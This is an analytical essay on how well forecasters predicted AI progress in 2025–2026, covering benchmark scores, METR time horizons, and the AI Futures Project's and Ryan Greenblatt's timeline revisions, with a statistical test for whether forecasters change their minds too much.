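A year later, forecasters asked about the same kind of benchmark expected progress to be far slower than it was. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began monthly surveys of 339 experts, alongside superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert expected a score of 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, while the median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of the experts expected saturation, defined as a score of 90% or more.

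Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, joined the panel in August 2025 and forecast a best score of 32% at the end of 2026. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The benchmark was saturated more than four years before the date the experts had forecast.

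Scores on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems, also exceeded the forecasts. The median expert on the panel, surveyed in November and December 2025, predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. Todd forecast 23% for the end of 2026, but puts the best score at 53% by the end of 2025.

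This miss is less impressive than it looks because the test had only 15 problems, according to a comment on the institute's report. A score of 33% is five correct answers, and 53% would be eight. The standard error of a single score near 33% is about 12 percentage points. The makers also change the problems over time, and the question counts the best score on any set, so one easy set or lucky run can decide the outcome. The experts still underestimated progress, but the test could not measure by how much.

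### Time horizons in 2026

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports forecasts of METR's 80% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes four times out of five. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the best value was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which exceeded the public's forecast more than seven months early and was within half an hour of the other two.

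The experts' median forecast implied growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of December. That is 1.18 doublings in 255 days, or one every seven months, which was METR's older estimate, so the forecast implied that the faster growth would end immediately. The doubling time of 131 days estimated for models since 2023 would have given about 5.8 hours by December. Todd had forecast 6 hours, which still seemed on track in October.

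In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast the 50% horizon for the end of the year on the blog Planned Obsolescence, giving a median of 24 hours, a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th of about 40. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. Cotra later explained that the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and that 24 allowed for the possibility that the recent trend was faster.

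By early March, after METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours by December, if anyone could still measure it. METR's estimate alone was too uncertain to justify such a large revision, but Cotra also had evidence from the test suite, where Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks that would take people more than eight hours, at least some of the time.

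In November, METR reported a horizon of 27 hours on its new suite. If that figure is comparable with the older horizons, the January forecast was nearly right and the March guess was too high by a factor of almost four. The new suite may be stricter, so neither conclusion is certain. The case still shows how a forecaster can abandon a good forecast for a worse one after a single surprising reading.

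A forum post from February 2026 predicted a slowdown and gave a mechanism for it, which is the kind of argument Scott Alexander asked for from people who predict plateaus. The post attributed the faster growth to companies spending more of their computation on reinforcement learning, which had started as a small share. Once that share was large, companies would no longer be able to raise it quickly, so doubling times would lengthen from about 3.5 months back to seven, starting in 2026 and finishing in 2027. METR's November estimate of the doubling time was still about 3.6 months, so the slowdown had not shown up by then, though the prediction still has a year to run.

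### Was the mistake to expect reversion?

Todd gives two main reasons why the forecasts underestimated progress. First, nobody knew in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, so Todd often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. Second, Todd did not fully appreciate that going from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%.

Assuming a pace halfway between the old one and the new one is a form of shrinkage, and on some scales it produces only a small error. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, a forecast of 10 points a year, the halfway pace, would have been 6 points too low after 18 months, which is about five months of progress at the faster pace. Todd's FrontierMath forecast missed by much more. It put the score at 32% at the end of 2026, only 8 points above o3's score two years earlier, so it allowed for far less than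 half of the recent gains.

The second explanation is right about the low end of the scale, but at higher scores, steady doubling soon passes 100%. A log-odds projection behaves in almost the same way near zero and stays below 100%, but it still depends on where the window starts. FrontierMath scores rose from 24% after o3's announcement to 40.7% a year later, and a log-odds line through those readings gives 55% for September 2026. If the window starts just before o3, at 2%, the line gives 91%, close to the actual 94%. A forecaster who treated the o3 jump as a one-off would have forecast far too low a score on either scale.

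To test shrinkage, the table compares the outcomes for three indicators with forecasts that extend half or all of the recent pace. The benchmark forecasts use log-odds, and the MATH forecast starts from the 2022 reading. For time horizons, the recent pace is METR's original estimate for models since 2024, one doubling every 109 days.

| Indicator and date | Latest reading | Half the recent pace | All of the recent pace | Outcome |
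|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2023 | 50.3% | 82% | 95% | 69.6% |
| FrontierMath, September 2026 | 40.7% | 72% | 91% | 94% |
| 50% time horizon, November 2026 | 4.8 hours | 15 hours | 49 hours | 27 hours (new suite) |

Shrinkage would have helped on MATH, where progress fell to about a quarter of its earlier pace after Minerva, but hurt on FrontierMath, where progress sped up further. The time horizon grew at about three-quarters of the recent pace, which put it between the two forecasts. These three cases are hand-picked, but they suggest that no fixed amount of shrinkage would have worked.

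A damped trend could have forecast the right time horizon while getting the growth rate wrong. With a damping factor of 0.95 a month, it gives 26 hours for November 2026, almost exactly the outcome. By then, however, the damped curve doubles only every six or seven months, and it levels off at about 190 hours. METR's measurements show much faster growth, so the same forecast would probably be too low a year later.

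Regression to the mean is a reason to expect a fast reading to fall back when luck produced it. It is a much weaker reason to expect a faster trend to end when the trend appears on many separate tests and has a known cause. The speed-up since 2024 met both conditions, appearing on many tests and coinciding with models trained by reinforcement learning to reason step by step. The gains from this training could still run out, but a forecaster who expects that to happen soon needs evidence about the cause, as the February post tried to provide, because the age of the old trend is not enough.

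Expecting saturation was a separate, smaller mistake in this case. Cotra's January forecast for the Epoch index implied a score of about 85% on FrontierMath at the end of 2026, but Cotra lowered this to about 80% because progress usually slows near the ceiling. The adjustment moved the forecast about five points further from the outcome.

### Forecasts that were too fast

The leaders of AI companies have mostly been too optimistic. Todd thinks they were only a little too optimistic, and suggests that whatever they predicted for six months ahead tended to happen in six to 18 months. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is harsher, marking as misses four of the five well-known predictions it had settled by September 2026. The misses included Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human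 by the end of that year, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce.

The two assessments use different standards. The ledger counts a prediction that comes true six months late as a miss, while Todd would call it nearly right. For someone planning around a date, the length of the delay matters more than whether the prediction counts as a miss.

The deadline for Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027 has not yet passed. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave the prediction about a 6% chance of coming true, under its own definition of powerful AI.

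The scenario *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI very rapidly taking over AI research. Todd cites the project's own estimate that events have moved at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. At that pace, a milestone that the scenario placed 24 months after publication would arrive after 27 to 34 months. But revenue has grown faster than in the scenario, which gave the largest AI company revenue of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. Todd notes that the scenario described what its authors thought most likely, which came earlier than their median.

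AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that three of the project's staff finished 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413 in the 2025 survey. They did worst on SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench, where they had expected too much progress.

One projected crossing date was close. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute extended a straight line through AI systems' results on its ForecastBench test and projected that they would match superforecasters in about November 2026. In July 2026 it announced that several models were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, as de Neufville reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). Whether the models have matched superforecasters is disputed. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human results date from a single exercise in 2024. "Indistinguishable"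 is also a weak threshold, because noisier results make it easier to reach.

### Which forecasts get scored

These forecasts are not a random sample. The ledger collects the most prominent predictions, which tend to be extreme, so it shows people expecting too much progress. Todd scored personal forecasts along with surveys about benchmarks that had just moved very fast, and found that almost everyone expected too little progress. Steinhardt noticed a similar selection effect among experts, since those who register a forecast may be more likely to be right.

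Scoring forecasts early also introduces bias. The best score on a benchmark can only go up, so a forecast that is too low can be proven wrong years before its date, while one that is too high can't be proven wrong until the date arrives. The experts' forecast of 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, for example, has already proved too low. Scoring 2030 forecasts in 2026 will therefore turn up mostly underestimates, whatever the forecasters' real tendency. In the 2025 survey, which Epoch AI scored after all its questions had come due, errors were more evenly split between overestimates and underestimates. Cotra's own forecasts in that survey were too high on almost every benchmark except FrontierMath.

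How a forecast turns out also depends on which tasks it covers. Cotra also made ten predictions in January 2026 about specific tasks, such as planning a child's party or solving the hardest problem at that year's Mathematical Olympiad. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) finds that AI was reaching these milestones 30–50% faster than expected, but the pace varied widely. Mathematics was well ahead, while there was no sign of an AI that could organise a wedding. Cotra had picked the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks are also easier for AI.

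Many of the misses are also correlated. FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and METR's time horizons all rose quickly in the same 18 months, so forecasts that were too low on all three are closer to one surprise than to three. These misses don't show whether forecasts made today, after many people have raised their expectations, will also be too low.

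## How have AI forecasters revised their dates, and were they right to?

It is too early to score most current AI forecasts, but readers can already judge the revisions, because forecasters often publish their reasons. The AI Futures Project is a good group to follow because its members have published four sets of dates since the end of 2025 and explained most of the changes.

### From 2027 to 2029 and back

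Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) built the scenario in *AI 2027* around 2027, the year they thought most likely, although their median dates were somewhat later. By the end of 2025, co-authors Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland had medians well beyond 2027.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around the end of 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
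| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | During 2027 | During 2027 |

An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. A superhuman AI researcher, a harder milestone, is an AI so capable that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers working without AI.

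Part of the lengthening of timelines in 2025 comes from comparing a most likely year with a median. The rest coincided with a new forecasting model, which turned METR's time horizons into a date for the automated coder. Slower progress also supported a later date. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. At that rate, the events the scenario placed in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029.

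### Sorting the reasons

The next three revisions all brought the dates forward. The table sorts the reasons that the group gave.

| Revision | New evidence | Changed scale | Changed model | Changed judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 | Switch to version 1.1 of METR's time horizons | Minor updates | Faster doubling time after re-analysis; shorter horizon required for an automated coder |
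| August 2026 | Staff surveys, company revenue, progress at 70–90% of the scenario's pace | None | Two new ways to date the automated coder; simulated training runs | Weights for each method; some parameters |
| November 2026 | METR's report on Anthropic; Anthropic's data on how much research it has automated | None | Several simple extrapolations; old model restricted to match METR's estimate | Overall forecasts |

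In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) summarized their reasons for revising their forecasts in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, writing that AI coding had progressed faster than they expected. The reasons they list are more mixed. Kokotajlo cut the estimated doubling time of time horizons from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut it to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon that an automated coder would need from three years to one.

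A rough calculation shows which change mattered most. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, which is 12.3 doublings short of three working years and 10.7 short of one. At a constant pace, the shorter doubling time brings the date forward by about 18 months, and the lower requirement by another six. (The group's own dates are earlier than this calculation would give, because its model lets AI speed up research along the way.)

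The largest cause of the April revision may have been METR's remeasurement of existing models. Version 1.1 shortened METR's estimates of the doubling time by about a fifth. Taking a fifth off 5.5 months gives 4.4, which would account for all of Lifland's revision to the doubling time and most of Kokotajlo's. This is only a guess, because the group did not say how much each reason contributed.

Even then, the revision could be right. If version 1.1 is the better measurement, the old date was based on an error, and a forecaster should correct it in full and at once. But that correction happens only once, while someone who thought a single quarter's progress had moved the date by 18 months would expect more revisions like it.

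Opus 4.6 also entered the calculation three times. Its horizon was one of the new data points, it helped justify the faster doubling time, and Kokotajlo lowered the requirement because the model was so impressive. Using a model does give somewhat different evidence from measuring its horizon, but METR's estimate of that horizon was very imprecise, so it is a weak basis for several adjustments in the same direction.

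In their August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) described their timelines as slightly shorter but not much changed. But Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder had moved about seven months earlier in four and a half months, so the time left until that date had shrunk by almost a year.

The main change was to the method. Nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would have, so the group added a forecast based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Its simplest version assumes that the uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. With Kokotajlo's estimates of an uplift of 2 now, a doubling time of 5 months and a requirement of 20, the wait is

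$$5 \times \log_2\frac{20-1}{2-1} \approx 21 \text{ months}$$

which gives May 2028. The starting value is very uncertain. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considered too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. An Anthropic staff survey in April gave an average of 4. Starting from 1.2 moves the date to May 2029, and starting from 4 moves it to September 2027.

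Staff surveys also influenced the estimated doubling time. In May, METR (2026) had reviewed an earlier Anthropic report and concluded that its staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size and framing, and because people struggle to give calibrated answers to such questions. Lifland and Kokotajlo's group partly allowed for this by using a longer doubling time than the surveys implied. The survey trend is still informative if staff overestimate their uplift by a constant factor, but not if their enthusiasm is growing.

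### Greenblatt after GPT-5

Ryan Greenblatt's August 2025 revision shows that a later forecast can be justified even when the latest measured trend is fast. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt estimated that METR's time horizons had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 over the longer run. Yet Greenblatt lowered the probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%.

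Greenblatt had expected even faster progress. At the start of 2025, he thought it plausible that large increases in reinforcement learning would take time horizons to 8 hours by August, but GPT-5's was a little over 2 hours. The result was therefore a negative surprise, even though the trend had sped up.

Greenblatt also noted that the speed-up seemed consistent with a one-time jump when OpenAI released o3, followed by progress at close to the historical rate. Greenblatt therefore expected a doubling time of about 170 days over the next two years, between the recent pace and the long-run one. Reaching an 80% horizon of one month by the start of 2028 would have required a doubling time of 96 days, which Greenblatt gave a probability of about 25%. Even then, full automation of research would probably take more than another year.

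One reader asked Greenblatt whether his update was too large a reaction to a single model. He replied on the Redwood Research blog that most of it came from 2025 as a whole and that GPT-5 had only prompted him to write it up.

The later record is mixed. Doubling every 170 days from GPT-5's original horizon gives about 15 hours by November 2026, far below METR's 27 hours on its new suite. Starting from GPT-5's longer horizon in version 1.1 gives 24 hours, which is close. But in November METR estimated a doubling time of about 110 days, so Greenblatt was probably too ready to expect the faster pace to fade. The revision from 25% to 15% was reasonable given the evidence at the time, but later evidence has mostly gone against it.

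### A test for changes of mind

Greenblatt moved the date back, and the AI Futures Project moved its dates back and then forward. A well-calibrated forecaster should sometimes change direction, even though this can look inconsistent. A forecaster who expects to give a higher probability next month should raise it now, so future changes should average zero, given what the forecaster knows today.

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turned this principle into a test. If π is the probability that a forecaster gives to an event, they define

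$$\text{movement} = \sum_t (\pi_{t+1}-\pi_t)^2, \qquad \text{uncertainty} = \pi_t(1-\pi_t)$$

"Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating" proves that for a forecaster who updates correctly, the expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the forecaster's probability. For example, someone watches two coin tosses and gives the probability that both are heads. It starts at 25%, so the uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75 = 3/16. If the first toss is tails, the probability falls to 0% and the movement is 1/16. If it is heads, the probability rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, and the movement is 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, the same as the fall in uncertainty.

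The next table shows two invented forecasters who give monthly probabilities for an event that eventually happens. Both start at 50%, where the uncertainty is 0.25.

| Forecaster | Start | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Month 5 | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging | 50% | 70% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% | 0.25 |
| Drifting | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% | 0.05 |

The swinging forecaster reversed direction twice and moved exactly as much as the theory predicts on average. The drifting forecaster looks steadier but moved only a fifth as much. If this drift recurred on one question after another, observers could predict each month's figure from the last, which would suggest that the forecaster was reacting too little to news.

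A single steady drift in a forecast does not show that the revisions were wrong, however. Augenblick and Rabin describe a politician who will win an election unless there is a gaffe. Each day without a gaffe raises the probability of victory slightly, so if there never is one, the forecast drifts upwards even though every revision is correct. Likewise, the probability of an AI breakthrough by a fixed date should fall slightly with each month that passes without one.

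It is also hard to show that a forecaster has revised too much. Under one of Augenblick and Rabin's bounds, a single forecast that starts at 50% would need movement (the sum of its squared changes) above 2.69 to fail at the usual 5% level, or more than 67 swings of 20 points. The test works better on many questions together. In a panel of more than three thousand people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events, Augenblick and Rabin found 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified, so those forecasters changed their minds too much on average.

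Median dates cannot fail this test. Augenblick and Rabin show that for any sequence of expected values, there is some situation in which a correct forecaster would probably produce it. The test requires probabilities for a fixed event, or at least the forecaster's uncertainty at each stage. Medians can also shift predictably. A forecaster who always puts the median arrival seven years away will push the date back by a year in every year without an arrival, and may still be well calibrated.

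The direction of the AI Futures Project's revisions is therefore only weak evidence that the group had been underreacting. It lengthened its timelines once and then shortened them three times in a row. If each revision were an independent coin toss, the last three would all go the same way a quarter of the time. But if a forecaster starts at 50% and each quarter receives a signal that is right 75% of the time, three signals in a row will agree about 44% of the time, because they all depend on the same truth.

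Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, argues that forecasters who made large revisions in November were mostly correcting earlier failures to revise, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing a faster internal pace for months. Hindsight may weaken this as evidence of a general bias toward revising too late, because it is easier to see which company statements deserved belief after an outsider has checked some of them.

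### Twice the historical rate

The November revision was by far the largest. In August, Lifland's median date for an automated coder was January 2030. Less than three months later, Lifland expected a superhuman AI researcher, a harder milestone, in 2027. Kokotajlo, the most bullish member in August, had given that milestone a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, name METR's estimate of the pace of model improvement at Anthropic as the biggest single reason for their revision. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computation, staffing and AI use. Their main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on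 it had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). This is the main public evidence for METR's overall estimate that the pace had roughly doubled (range 1.3 to 3 times).

METR also guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland and colleagues converted this into an AI-driven speed-up by a factor of 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%.

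They then tried several ways of forecasting the superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Old model, restricted to runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up now | February 2027 |
| Recent pace continues with no further acceleration | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in Anthropic's automation of research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Trend in uplift per point of the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
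| Trend in self-reported uplift | Mid-2028 |

The second row has the best argument for a large revision, which is that the recent pace alone gives a date in 2027, without assuming runaway self-improvement. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in computation did not explain the acceleration, and saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop it from increasing over the next year.

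Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a doubled pace of AI progress is more significant than it sounds. Part of that progress comes from larger training runs, which AI has not sped up much, so doubling the overall pace requires software improvements to arrive about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra widens this range to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty. Finding these improvements takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the software speed-up, or about 4 to 9 times. Cotra raises this to around 10 because the easiest ideas run out sooner when research goes faster. Anthropic staff informally report an uplift of about 12.

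The same reasoning magnifies any error in METR's estimate. An overall pace 1.3 times the old one implies a labour uplift of only about 2, while a pace 3 times the old one implies an uplift of 16 to 25, before any allowance for ideas running out. Agreement with the staff's figure of 12 is mildly reassuring, but METR had already warned about such self-reports.

One argument against a revision this large is that the benchmark evidence is weak. Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the data, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, and METR is uncertain how their well-specified tasks relate to wider ability.

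The start of the fast period matters too. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview and no other change of pace. Adding unreleased models makes that explanation much harder to defend and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Anthropic's redactions prevent readers from examining most of the remaining evidence. METR saw more than it could publish, which is a reason to give its judgement more weight than the public figures would justify, but readers cannot check that judgement.

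The 4% figure also overstates the surprise, because it is the probability that the true speed-up would reach 1.7, whereas METR reported an uncertain estimate. Suppose a forecaster had a median of 1.25, with a 4% chance of more than 1.7, and shrinks the logarithm of the speed-up as described earlier. The revised figure is then well below 1.7. It is about 1.5 if METR's estimate is as precise as its 95% interval for the benchmark trend, and a little over 1.3 if the range of 1.3 to 3 is an 80% interval.

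That calculation may be too cautious, because it assumes that the forecaster's earlier uncertainty was about right. A forecaster who had doubts about the old model should give METR's evidence more weight. The forecaster also had grounds for a higher starting point. Mowshowitz points out that six weeks earlier Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5, although Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

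The earliest date, February 2027, deserves the least weight. Lifland and colleagues got it by keeping the old model's parameters and discarding every run that did not match METR's estimate. That left a small, extreme fraction of the runs from a model they think was wrong, though they could not reach strong conclusions about why. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates became later. The other methods agree fairly well, but most depend on Anthropic's data or METR's reading of it, so an error in that data would affect all of those at once.

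Moving a forecast towards 2027 can still be reasonable. In August, Lifland gave a 10% chance of an automated coder by June 2027, which implies perhaps a 15% chance of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of that year. A calibrated forecaster who starts at 15% will later reach 50% or more at most 30% of the time (15/50), which is often enough that one such jump is not proof of a mistake.

Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, while the whole group considers it likely if nobody deliberately slows development. Because the public evidence is weak, Mowshowitz's figure seems better supported, but the two views differ by much less than Lifland's forecast moved between August and November.
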